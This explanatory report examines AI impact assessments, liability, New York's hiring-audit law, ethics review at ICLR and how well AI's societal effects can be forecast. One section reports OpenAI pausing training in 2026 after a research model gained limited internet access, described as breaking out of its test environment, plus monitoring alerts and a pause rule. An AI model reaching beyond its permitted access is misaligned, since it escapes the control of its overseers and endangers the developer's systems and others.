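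Relying on liability after release doesn't avoid the problem of foresight. Legal Planet's *NEPA in the Supreme Court (Part III)* (2024) explains that courts use foreseeability to decide how far responsibility reaches. A defendant is generally liable for later harm that was foreseeable. This is a problem for people who say that AI's effects are unknowable and that liability will deal with them. Victims will probably get nothing from a negligence claim if the developer couldn't have foreseen the harm, and a developer that could have foreseen it could also have written it down before release.

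Negligence law may discourage developers from assessing possible harms before release, because an internal memo that predicts a harm is strong evidence against the developer if someone sues. A duty to assess would help, since every developer would have to do an assessment and claimants could use it as evidence.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its product causes even if the developer was careful. The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, but the worry about favoring large firms returns. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes the researcher Jeremy Howard, who compares an AI model to a word processor or a web browser. The maker of such a tool can't ensure that it is never used for harm, and Howard thinks that if makers were liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make one. So a small developer might prefer a $40,000 assessment to the risk of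 unlimited liability.

### Where liability fails

Compensation can't reverse a death or recall model weights that thousands of people have copied. Liability helps with harm like this only if the threat of paying damages changes what the developer does beforehand.

The threat of lawsuits is weak when harm is spread thinly. If a faulty system costs a million people $50 each, the total is $50 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $50. A class action, in which many people sue together, can help if the victims find out and their cases are similar enough. If only one victim in ten gets paid, the developer bears a tenth of the cost, and courts would have to award ten times each victim's loss to give the developer the right incentive.

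Other harms are hard to trace to their cause. In the earlier welfare example, a tool raised the number of wrong decisions in one group from 8,000 to 12,000 a year. Suppose the 12,000 include the 8,000 that caseworkers would have got wrong anyway. Then there is a one-in-three chance that the tool caused the error in any one claimant's case. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so all 12,000 claimants could lose if they sued the developer, even though its tool caused 4,000 of the errors. Statistics for the whole group would show the increase, but somebody would have to collect them, and a person who loses a claim or a job often doesn't know that software was involved.

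A harm can also be larger than the developer can pay for, as with the company in the earlier example that would go bankrupt after the first $200 million of a $2 billion disaster. Lawmakers could require such a company to insure the full amount. With a 5% chance of disaster, the insurer would want a premium of at least $100 million, so the company would rather spend $50 million on fixing the fault. But the insurer would first have to estimate the chance of disaster, so it would examine the system before release, and compulsory insurance would in effect be third-party assessment by a company that loses money if it is wrong.

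### What resilience adds

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, whoever caused it. It improves, for example, when a hospital's radiologists still practise reading scans unaided and can take over if the software fails, or when bank staff call customers back before acting on an urgent phone request, even if they recognise the voice.

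These precautions work even if the attacker downloaded a model whose developer no longer exists. They also work against harms that no assessor predicted, which is their great advantage over forecasting.

If organisations change slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues themselves argue, they will also be slow to build their defences. This matters less for harms that come from adoption, which would also arrive slowly, but it matters a lot for hacking. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a small hospital may need months to replace old software. Defenders also need to know what to prepare for, which they can learn from tests before release.

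### Which releases suit this approach

The case for acting after release is strongest when the developer can withdraw the product, the harm shows up quickly, and the victims can identify and sue someone who can pay. The table applies these conditions to some typical releases.

| Release | Can the developer take it back? | Can victims trace the harm? | Can somebody pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduling assistant for offices | Yes | Usually | Yes |
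| Cancer software for hospitals | Yes, but missed tumours may be fatal | Often, if the hospital keeps records | Usually |
| A tool that ranks job seekers | Yes | Rarely | Yes, but few people would claim |
| A frontier model on the developer's servers | Mostly | Sometimes | Not for the worst harms |
| Published weights of a frontier model | No | Rarely | Not for the worst harms |

Rules that act after release suit the scheduling assistant very well. If it double-books meetings, customers complain within days and the company fixes it or loses them, so a long assessment before release would waste money. Published weights fit worst because they meet none of the conditions. The tool for job seekers is also a poor fit, though it looks harmless by comparison, because hardly anyone would notice what went wrong.

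Most research papers don't meet the conditions either, because nobody can unpublish a method or easily sue its authors. Releasing first is still sensible for most theory because the expected harm is tiny. A paper that makes it much easier to design a poison is different, and Thierer's exception for concrete threats would presumably cover it. But somebody has to read such a paper before publication to notice that the exception applies. For the scheduling assistant, the same check might take only an afternoon.

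## Whether assessments change what is built and released

Supporters of impact assessment believe that it affects decisions, because a developer who has to write down whom a product could hurt will sometimes notice a problem while it is still easy to fix. Critics reply that organisations write the assessment after they have made their decisions, so it adds paperwork without changing the product.

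It is hard to tell whether assessments change what is built and released, because nobody can observe what an organisation would have done without one. If a company quietly drops a feature after reading its own draft assessment, outsiders see neither the feature nor the reason. Many studies therefore rely on the text of the assessments or on participants' accounts. At Stanford, for example, most of the participants who responded said the review had influenced their research. Only a few studies track what happened to the work afterwards.

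### What authors change after an ethics flag

In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) did this for papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference. Reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review. ICLR publishes every submission with its reviews, including the papers it rejects, so outsiders can see what a reviewer objected to and look for the paper later.

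The researchers found 2,498 flagged papers among 47,893 submissions. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. Authors often change a paper's title or co-authors before resubmitting, so the researchers checked likely matches by hand and identified 446 resubmissions.

For each one, they compared the parts of the two versions that the reviewer's concern applied to. They counted changes to methods, such as data, models and tests, and changes to procedures, such as consent, access and release. They put new wording about harms or limitations in a separate category.

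| What changed after the flag | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

Authors therefore changed the research itself in 76 cases, or 17%. Some restricted access to their data or removed details that identified people. Others added safety tests or obtained approval from a review board.

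To find out why so few did, the researchers read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions in their replies to reviewers, who could still raise their scores. After a rejection, those reviewers had no more say, and many of the concessions were missing from the next version. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, while the others wanted technical changes. In one case, the reviewer who stressed ethics gave the paper a 6 and the others gave it a 4 or 5, so an author who wanted it accepted had little reason to spend time on the ethics reviewer.

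Three authors agreed to an interview, and all said review affects the paper more than the project. One compared it to a coin flip. Another had cut a disputed part of the paper, rewritten the introduction and recruited 5,000 people to relabel data, but still considered the main criticism a matter of presentation.

Better wording can still be useful. For example, a hospital that reads an honest account of a method's limits may decide not to rely on that method. But better wording won't help the people whose data the authors collected without consent.

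The 17% could be too low or too high an estimate of the effect of flags. Nishi and colleagues point out that the figure excludes projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. They couldn't match 1,411 of the rejected or withdrawn papers to a later version. If a flag had ended one in ten of those projects, that would be 141, almost twice as many as the 76 that changed. The figure could also be too high, because the study has no comparison group of papers without flags. Authors revise rejected papers anyway, and some of the 76 might have added a safety test without a flag.

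A flag can also be mistaken, in which case the authors were right to ignore it. The study also leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, most of which the conference presumably accepted. Their authors may have made more changes, since reviewers could still have insisted on them. So the result is good evidence that authors rarely act on a concern once reviewers have no power over the paper, but it doesn't show that ethics review as a whole achieves nothing. Many flags are also about how researchers treat data and participants, which is only part of a societal impact assessment.

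### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses such software must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The audit is much narrower than an impact assessment. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7. In American practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

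*Null Compliance* (2024) covers the first months. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

Most of the employers' silence could have been lawful, because the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of its staff. Each employer judges for itself whether it meets any of these conditions, so two firms can use the same software and only one may have to audit it. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, reports that an early version would have covered most such tools, but the city changed the law's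 scope late in the drafting.

An employer may also have posted no audit because it doesn't use such software, is waiting for an auditor, or has hidden a finished audit. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". When the researchers wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

The audits that employers did post were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. A lawyer might well advise against posting a bad ratio, because it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue over discrimination. A lawsuit could cost far more than the fine for not posting, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

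Selective posting can make the public picture worse than no picture. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If nine in ten of the employers with good results post them, but only one in ten of those with bad results, the public sees 54 good audits and four bad ones. The tools would appear to pass 93% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. (These numbers are invented.)

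The law changed at least one decision. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York City but still uses it elsewhere. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because nobody has to measure how fairly human recruiters choose.

Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency in charge had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The agency mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports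 that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why it gets so few complaints or to set up a way of finding violations without them. Given the hotline's problems, a low number of complaints is very weak evidence of how many employers comply.

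The city has a similar problem with its own software. A later state audit noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also ordered a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees. That study might have been more useful before the audit law took effect, when researchers could still have recorded a baseline.

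### Canada's duty and environmental statements

Canada's federal duty is closer to a full impact assessment, and a higher impact level brings stricter safeguards. To lower the level, a department has to complete a new assessment, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. Putting the safeguards in place isn't enough.

It is less clear how many departments comply. When the rules were new, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relayed a newspaper report that the government had received only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. The defence department had failed to do one. Departments have published more since then, and World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half of the published assessments concern the immigration department. That department may automate far more decisions than the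 others, or the others may leave assessments out. We can't tell which from the published assessments, because they don't show which other systems should have one.

Officials told the World Privacy Forum that assessments get better when lawyers and subject specialists work on them with IT staff, who often used to write them alone. But a better assessment may not lead to any change in the system itself.

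Environmental impact statements have been in use for more than fifty years, but they may change projects in a way that is hard to see in the statements themselves. *An Institutional View of AIAs* (2021), a draft by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, recounts Bradley Karkkainen's argument that much of their effect comes from the cost of preparing a full statement. A project that adopts measures the authorities have accepted before can get by with a much shorter review, so planners who want to avoid the full statement have a reason to reduce the damage early.

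If Karkkainen is right, many of the projects that changed most never had a full statement. Nearly all federal reviews do use a shorter form of review, but that would also be true if most projects were minor to begin with. The argument about incentives is therefore plausible but untested.

Selbst's draft also cites a review of social impact assessment, the related practice of judging how a project will affect communities. The review found that people outside the process see it at best as a source of small improvements, and at worst as an attempt to make a project look legitimate. Regulators had little capacity to check quality, so project owners tended to write assessments that just met the minimum. This suggests that assessments more often adjust projects than stop them, though people's opinions of a process are weak evidence of its effects.

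### When OpenAI stopped work

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. No societal impact assessment had called for the pause. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access.

Two earlier interruptions that summer were also responses to events that had already happened. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks. Some staff began using it and saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed. The company suspended access and used the failures to write new tests.

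In August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold longer while the company gathered more evidence from smaller runs, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI also wrote a rule for pausing training. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

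These cases show that a developer will give up valuable training time when the danger is concrete and could hurt the developer as well. A model that breaks out of its test environment could damage the developer's systems or get the developer sued. A forecast that the same model will put translators out of work is much easier to ignore, because it is uncertain and the translators would bear the loss.

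Foresight may still have helped. OpenAI's governance framework from May 2026 had already listed loss of human control as a risk, so staff presumably recognized what they saw in September. Outsiders cannot tell whether they would have reacted as quickly without the framework.

### Why organisations comply on paper

*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) offers an explanation that fits most of this. Assessment requirements are meant to make firms think about social effects early and reduce harm, and to create a record of what firms decided and tested so that lawmakers can learn from it later. Both aims depend on the firm, since only the people who build a system know enough to assess it. That gives firms a lot of discretion, which they will tend to use to protect their profits and avoid lawsuits.

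This can happen without bad faith, because staff translate a new duty into terms their organisation already uses. Selbst's draft cites research that found companies took data security more seriously than customers' privacy because a breach has a clearer effect on profits. In New York, employers had reason to treat a bias audit as a source of legal risk. Nishi's authors seem to have treated an ethics flag as an obstacle to publication. Both groups could deal with the problem as they saw it without changing the tool or the research.

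Selbst therefore expects the early-design aim to succeed only in organisations that feel a social obligation and want to do more than comply. He finds the record-keeping aim more promising, because lawmakers can learn something even if many firms comply only in part.

New York's experience supports the pessimistic half of this argument more than the optimistic half. Lawmakers can learn from partial compliance only if the missing audits resemble the published ones. If employers hold back the bad audits, a lawmaker who studies the rest will conclude that hiring software is fair. AI companies are reporting less about social impact, which raises the same worry. Still, because New York's law required employers to post something, researchers and state auditors could identify its loopholes, and other cities can use those findings to write a better law.

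The form of the questions also matters. In Canada's questionnaire, departments state whether a system uses data from several sources, but a later reader learns almost nothing from a "yes". In the draft, Selbst prefers open questions about where the data came from, why the team chose them and what effects it expects. If an unforeseen problem later appears, investigators can use the answers to look for the decision that caused it. Open answers are harder to score and compare, so a government with hundreds of systems would probably need both kinds of question.

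### What might give an assessment force

Several features could make an assessment harder to ignore. The evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | How it would work | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Early timing | The team can still change the data and the design | Some evidence, mostly from participants' own reports |
| Money or market access | The organisation loses something if it ignores a finding | Some evidence, mainly that it produces promises |
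| Publication | Outsiders can check the assessment | Evidence that it fails when organisations can choose to stay silent |
| Right of challenge | Affected people can demand an answer or go to court | Some evidence from environmental law, conjecture for AI |
| Memory across venues | The next reviewer learns about the earlier concern | Conjecture |

In the review histories that Nishi and colleagues read, many of the authors' concessions disappeared once reviewers lost their power over the outcome, even though the authors, the project and the concern stayed the same. This is unusually direct evidence about leverage, but the researchers picked the 25 cases by hand, so nobody knows how common the pattern is. Still, it suggests that a condition should stay in force until somebody has checked the change. In 2020, NeurIPS accepted seven papers on condition that their authors revised them before publication.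 A funder could similarly hold back the last part of a grant until the team had done what it promised. New York's law has no such condition, so a tool can stay on the market even with a terrible ratio.

The case for early assessment rests largely on common sense. Stanford's reviewers got involved early, but they also controlled access to money and talked to the teams, so Stanford's survey can't show which of these mattered. Nishi and colleagues propose that conferences require a short ethics submission before researchers collect data or run experiments. They haven't tested this, and it would burden those whose plans change every few weeks.

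Publishing assessments seems to have an effect only when some readers have expertise and organisations can't opt out. The students in New York struggled to find the audits, and even a job seeker who found one would have struggled to understand it. But the state's auditors found the 17 potential problems by reading audits that companies had already published. *Null Compliance* recommends that a law cover any tool that ranks or scores applicants, however the employer says it uses the score, and that employers send their audits to one public register in a standard format. These changes would remove most of the innocent explanations when an employer publishes no audit. Selbst's draft warns that firms may respond to compulsory publication by writing more vaguely, which a standard format could only partly prevent.

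A right of challenge has barely been tested in AI. Job seekers can't sue under New York's law, and the complaint line barely worked. Environmental lawsuits can't force an agency to choose the less harmful option, but the prospect of a long delay may persuade it to change its plans and settle. If challenges work through the threat of delay, they will affect a company in a hurry more than a welfare office, whether or not the objection is sound. Challenges also require money and expert help, which many people affected by hiring or benefits software don't have.

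Memory across venues addresses a gap that Nishi and colleagues found in the current system, where a concern raised at one conference can be missed at the next. If each reviewer has a one-in-four chance of raising a certain concern, a new panel of four will miss it 32% of the time. Over two more submissions, the chance that at least one panel misses it is about 53%. The researchers want authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, that an earlier reviewer flagged the paper, and whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then look at the concern without passing on the earlier reviews or scores.

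A mistaken flag could stay attached to a harmless paper, so its authors need the right to dispute it. Employers would benefit from a similar system for hiring tools. New York has no central register of audits, so a firm about to buy a tool can't easily look up how it performed elsewhere.

A conference could test the idea with fairly little effort. It could ask a random half of the authors whose work had been flagged earlier to disclose the flags, then compare how many in each half had changed their methods. The flags are already on record at ICLR, so the organisers could identify many of these papers even if the authors said nothing.

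## How well societal effects can be foreseen

An assessment that changes a decision does good only if its predictions are roughly right. If a hospital rejects cancer software because of a harm that would never have occurred, its patients may be worse off than if nobody had assessed the software. How likely the predictions are to be right depends a lot on what the assessor doesn't know.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

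The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved the word "risk" for cases where people can measure the chances. An insurer can't tell whether a particular house will burn down, but knows from past fires roughly how many houses in 10,000 will. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can work out such a figure, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others.

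Andy Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, describes a condition he calls ignorance, in which people don't know all the possible outcomes. His examples include damage to the ozone layer and mad cow disease. In both cases, people outside the formal risk assessments noticed the early warnings first.

All three occur with AI:

- **Risk:** A start-up that has tested its cancer software on thousands of scans from similar hospitals can estimate how many tumours it will miss.
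- **Uncertainty:** Anyone can imagine radiologists growing careless once software marks scans as clear, but there is no firm basis for calling this 10% or 60% likely.
- **Ignorance:** After OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, some people tried to misuse it in ways the company hadn't anticipated. It couldn't have estimated the chance of something that wasn't on its list.

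The term "deep uncertainty" covers cases where experts can't agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes.

Stirling also describes ambiguity, where people disagree about what counts as harm. If a lonely man talks to a chatbot for three hours a day, one assessor may record that it comforts him and another that he depends on it, and they could still disagree after watching him for a year.

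Some statisticians object that an assessor can always state a probability. Stirling accepts this, but says that under uncertainty no calculation can produce a single objective figure. Giving a range is more honest, and *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who says that a model has a 25–50% chance of producing inaccurate information, instead of a 40% chance.

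Assessors often leave out even the uncertainty they could measure. Wilson and colleagues reviewed research on the fairness of hiring tools and found that only one of 21 common metrics could express a probability. Researchers reported 75% of results without estimating how much they might vary. An assessor who reports only a tool's average result hides how much its results differ between employers. Suppose a tool's selection ratio for women averages 0.85 across employers, slightly above the usual warning level of 0.8. If the ratios follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, about 16% of employers will get a ratio below 0.8. If the standard deviation is 0.1, about 31% will.

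### Checking old environmental predictions

Environmental impact statements offer the best record of how such predictions turn out, because researchers have checked some projects years later.

In the 1980s, American researchers followed up 239 predicted effects from 29 statements on projects such as dams, highways and power stations. Only 15 predictions clearly contradicted what happened. The researchers' 120 interviews with people who knew the projects revealed just three effects that the statements had missed completely.

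However, only about 30% of the predictions were close to the outcome. Almost as many counted as accurate mainly because they were vague. For example, the statement for a housing development in St. Paul said that the school system had room for the extra pupils, which would have been true at the local school whether enrolment fell or doubled. The 29 statements contained 1,105 predictions in all. Fewer than a quarter of them included numbers, and only one gave a numerical probability.

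A later Australian audit covered only predictions that were precise enough to test. Their average accuracy, meaning how closely the predicted figure matched the actual one, was 44%. It was 33% for effects that turned out worse than predicted and 53% for those that were as predicted or milder.

Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects and could check 488 of them. They judged 79% of these accurate or nearly accurate, but that is only 44% of all 865. The 79% is much better than the American result, though the two studies used different standards.

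*Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, similarly concludes from such studies that assessors rarely miss an effect altogether but often get its size wrong. Assessors also tend to avoid mentioning uncertainty in their reports, partly because they want to look confident and not be challenged.

Two of the American failures are especially relevant to AI. Army engineers deepened a harbour channel near Boston so that larger tankers could use it. The digging went as planned, but the power station that had been the main customer for large tankers closed, and fewer large ships came. In Virginia, an impact statement for a housing estate ruled out bullets leaving a nearby firing range. Six years later, military police shot so inaccurately that a few dozen bullets hit the estate. The assessors understood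 the channel and the firing range well enough, but they didn't foresee what other people would do. The developer of a general-purpose model has the same problem with nearly every use of the model.

Predictions about AI are probably accurate less often. A developer can change a model every few weeks and its customers can find new uses for it, whereas a dam stays in one place and works in much the same way for decades. In the American study, predictions about controversial effects were also the least accurate, averaging 2.29 on a four-point scale compared with 2.80 overall. Predictions about safeguards were the most accurate, averaging 3.28, presumably because agencies were predicting their own behaviour.

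### How quickly technical assumptions expire

Technology forecasts have a mixed record. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reports that a panel of experts later judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Computing had followed steady trends in cost and performance, and extending such trends is much easier than predicting how people will use cheap computers.

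AI has recently improved so fast that an assessment can be out of date within months. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

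The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to a societal effect. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the index, reported 2.5% for the best agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

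Suppose a developer assessed an AI agent in October 2025 and concluded that freelancers had little to fear, since agents failed at more than 97 projects in 100. Thirteen months later, about half the time it takes to write an environmental impact statement, the best agent failed at about 59 in 100. Although that agent could complete about 41% of the projects, freelancers haven't necessarily lost that share of their work, since clients may take years to adopt such agents. The assessor has to predict how fast clients will adopt agents as well as how fast the technology will improve.

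Professional forecasters have trouble keeping up too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the forecasters in the update now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest estimate gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Another group, Sentinel, moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026).

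Still others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation. These forecasts concern somewhat different events, so the gap between 2027 and 2040 exaggerates the disagreement. Even so, well-informed people disagree by years about something that would affect almost every other prediction, and an assessor who relies on a single date implicitly takes a side in that disagreement.

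### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but held back the full version over concerns about malicious use. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four dangers: misleading news articles, impersonation, automated production of abusive or fake posts, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). KDnuggets' *Examining the Transformer Architecture* (2019) quotes a caveat about "other applications we can't yet anticipate".

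OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model nine months later. *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse up to then, though researchers had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

Those nine months don't show that OpenAI's fears about the full model were exaggerated, because only smaller versions were public during that time. The company also admitted that it couldn't know about every threat, and it thought misuse would become more likely as the text became more reliable and coherent. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) had already predicted that the problems of large models would grow.

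OpenAI could see much more of how people used GPT-3, because the model ran on the company's own servers. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company stopped hundreds of people and groups that tried to misuse the model. It had prepared mainly for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. But it also had to deal with spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies, which had been less prominent in its risk assessments. OpenAI had also limited the length of the texts GPT-3 could generate, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A trial showed that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and the company came to think that short posts might be the greater risk.

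The predicted influence operations did occur. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* describes a Russian group that used the company's models to write short political comments and fix the code of a Telegram bot, and another that used them to translate and edit articles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes an operation that placed long AI-written articles in mainstream Latin American media, much like the misleading news OpenAI had feared six years earlier. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes romance scams and fake recruitment messages.

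All four dangers appeared in some form, though with later models and sometimes years afterwards. OpenAI was mostly right about the kinds of misuse but much less right about which would be common and when. The prediction "People will use this for spam" is rather like the one about the schools in St. Paul, since almost any amount of spam would make it true. To judge a release, an assessor would need to know how many more people fall for scams than would have if the scammers had written their own messages. OpenAI's reports on scams and influence operations don't show that.

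### A use that researchers could test

Prediction can be much better for a single, well-defined use, such as breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read the images, or screening by radiologists with AI support. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Earlier results showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer.

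This trial turned an uncertainty into a risk in Knight's sense, because the women form a large group of similar cases and ordinary screening provides a real baseline. A Swedish hospital that introduces the same software in the same way can expect roughly the same result.

Even in this trial, the most important effect is less certain than the main figures suggest. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The percentages imply that for every 100 cancers in the ordinary group, screening found 74 and 26 appeared later. The corresponding figures in the AI group were about 95 and 23. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and some of these might never have made anyone ill. The trial doesn't show whether fewer women will die, or whether radiologists will read images less well after ten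 years of working with AI.

It was also a limited release, because the AI helped examine real patients. Testing on old images could not have given the same answer.

### Aids to foresight

Most assessors can't run a trial with 100,000 people, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to help them foresee effects, most commonly forms to fill in.

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023), 38 students worked in small teams to assess one of two imagined products, a general-purpose video chatbot or one that interviews job candidates. Each team filled in an existing impact assessment form from the Canadian government, a US government council or Microsoft. Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect, and some named effects that nobody had listed before the exercise, such as job losses.

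But the students' new concerns were mostly about topics in the forms they used. Five students who used Microsoft's form, which mentions stereotyping, added it to their concerns, and no one who used another form did. Only the American form asked about children, and several students who used it began to worry about them. A form can therefore remind people of harms its writers already knew about, but it probably helps much less with harms they didn't know about. The researchers didn't test for statistical significance. They also didn't have a group discuss the product without a form, so the discussion itself may explain some of the change.

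AI can help with brainstorming, at least for some products. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 people. Some teams used the Futures Wheel, in which they imagined that a product had become common, then wrote down what would happen next and what would follow from that. Other teams either wrote down what a particular person affected by the product might see, think and feel, or brainstormed freely.

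AI help improved participants' results for a chatbot companion but made little difference for software that allocates donated kidneys. Govers and colleagues suspect that current AI is less useful for tasks that need deep expertise. Participants used it less to come up with first ideas than to sort ideas and plan safeguards.

Neither experiment shows that people predicted the future better. The students' products didn't exist, and Govers and colleagues rated ideas on qualities such as plausibility and uniqueness. Plausibility is a risky standard, because an effect nobody has seen before may sound implausible. In 2019, for example, a workshop might well have rated fake news as more plausible than spam for dubious medicines.

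Some tools start from real events instead. *RiskLens* (2026) ranks past incidents by how closely they match a new product's technical features, operation and users. It builds on an earlier tool, Farsight, which shows developers incident reports related to what they are making. Starting from past incidents seems more promising for an ordinary product because it gives the assessor something like Knight's group of similar cases, but it can't help with a harm that has no precedent.

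### Whether longer lists predict better

A longer list of risks may not help assessors catch the harms they miss, because even a very long list can give little space to what people most often do with AI. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares 869 real incidents with the risks that developers report and with the 967 risks in the MIT Risk Repository, which come from 43 frameworks. Developers concentrated on technical problems and researchers on broader social effects. Both paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among the incidents. OpenAI was similarly surprised by medical spam.

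A longer list also leaves less time to study each item. In an invented example, ten kinds of harm will follow a release. A list of 20 includes six of them, and a list of 967 includes nine. A team with 100 hours can spend five hours on each item of the short list but only about six minutes on each item of the long one, so it might tick off the three extra harms without understanding them. The long list is more useful for a quick first look, after which the team can study the few items that seem to matter.

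Testing which lists predict best would require a good record of what went wrong, and the existing records are patchy. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) warns of reporting bias, since the databases contain only incidents that became public. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats their totals as a reasonable lower limit for most forms of harm, because so much goes unreported. But one database can count a single incident several times when news articles about it appear months apart.

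The number of incidents found depends heavily on the database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed children or could have. Of these, 1,143 came from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. Such counts also don't include how often people used the systems safely, so nobody can turn them into probabilities. A slow change, such as the decline of translation as a trade, may never appear as an incident.

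### How far ahead an assessor can see

The table gives a rough judgement for different effects. The evidence is strongest for the first row and thin for the last three.

| Effect | What an assessor can usually foresee | How long the prediction lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in one known use | Its size, with a margin of error | Until the software, the users or the setting changes |
| Misuse of a model | Most kinds, but not which will be common | Years for the kinds, months for the amounts |
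| Abilities of the next models | That they will improve | Months |
| Changes in people's skills and habits | Perhaps the direction | Unclear until someone has measured them for years |
| Effects across many organisations, as on a trade or an election | Several possible outcomes | No reliable range |
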